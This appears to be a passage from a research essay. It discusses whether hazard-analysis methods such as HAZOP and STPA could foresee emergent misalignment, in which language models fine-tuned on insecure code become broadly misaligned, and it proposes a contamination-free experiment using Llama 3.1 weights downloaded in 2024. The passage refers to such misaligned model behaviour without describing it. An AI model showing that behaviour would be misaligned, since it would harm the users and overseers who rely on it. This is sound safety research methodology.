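With w = 0.5, the error falls by 75%, and with w = 0.3, it falls by 51%. The effect is largest for surprising outcomes that the training text covered well. Emergent misalignment was both surprising and widely discussed, so a model that retained even a faint trace of it from training could appear to predict it remarkably well.

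Some researchers have trained models from scratch on dated text to rule this out. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) offers instruction-following models with fixed, downloadable weights. A model with a 2015 cutoff could in principle analyse the boat race. But the *DatedGPT* models have only 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They probably could not carry out a HAZOP on any system, so a blank worksheet from one of them would not be evidence about the method.

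Emergent misalignment is an easier case, because capable models already existed when researchers discovered it. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, about four months before Truthful AI noticed the effect. A copy downloaded then cannot have been trained on the result, whatever its stated cutoff. A researcher could give that model a plain description of the fine-tuning on insecure code and ask for a HAZOP, an STPA and an unstructured list of possible failures, each limited to 50 entries. Graders would then score every entry without knowing which method had produced it.

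The researcher would still know the outcome and could give it away in the description. Taking the wording from documents of the period would reduce that risk. Including fine-tuning runs that caused no unusual failure would show how often the model predicts broad misalignment regardless of the data. If the mechanism appeared in the structured lists but not in the unstructured one, that would be evidence for the guidewords, since the same model with the same knowledge would have written them all. If it appeared in none of them, a stronger model might still have identified it.
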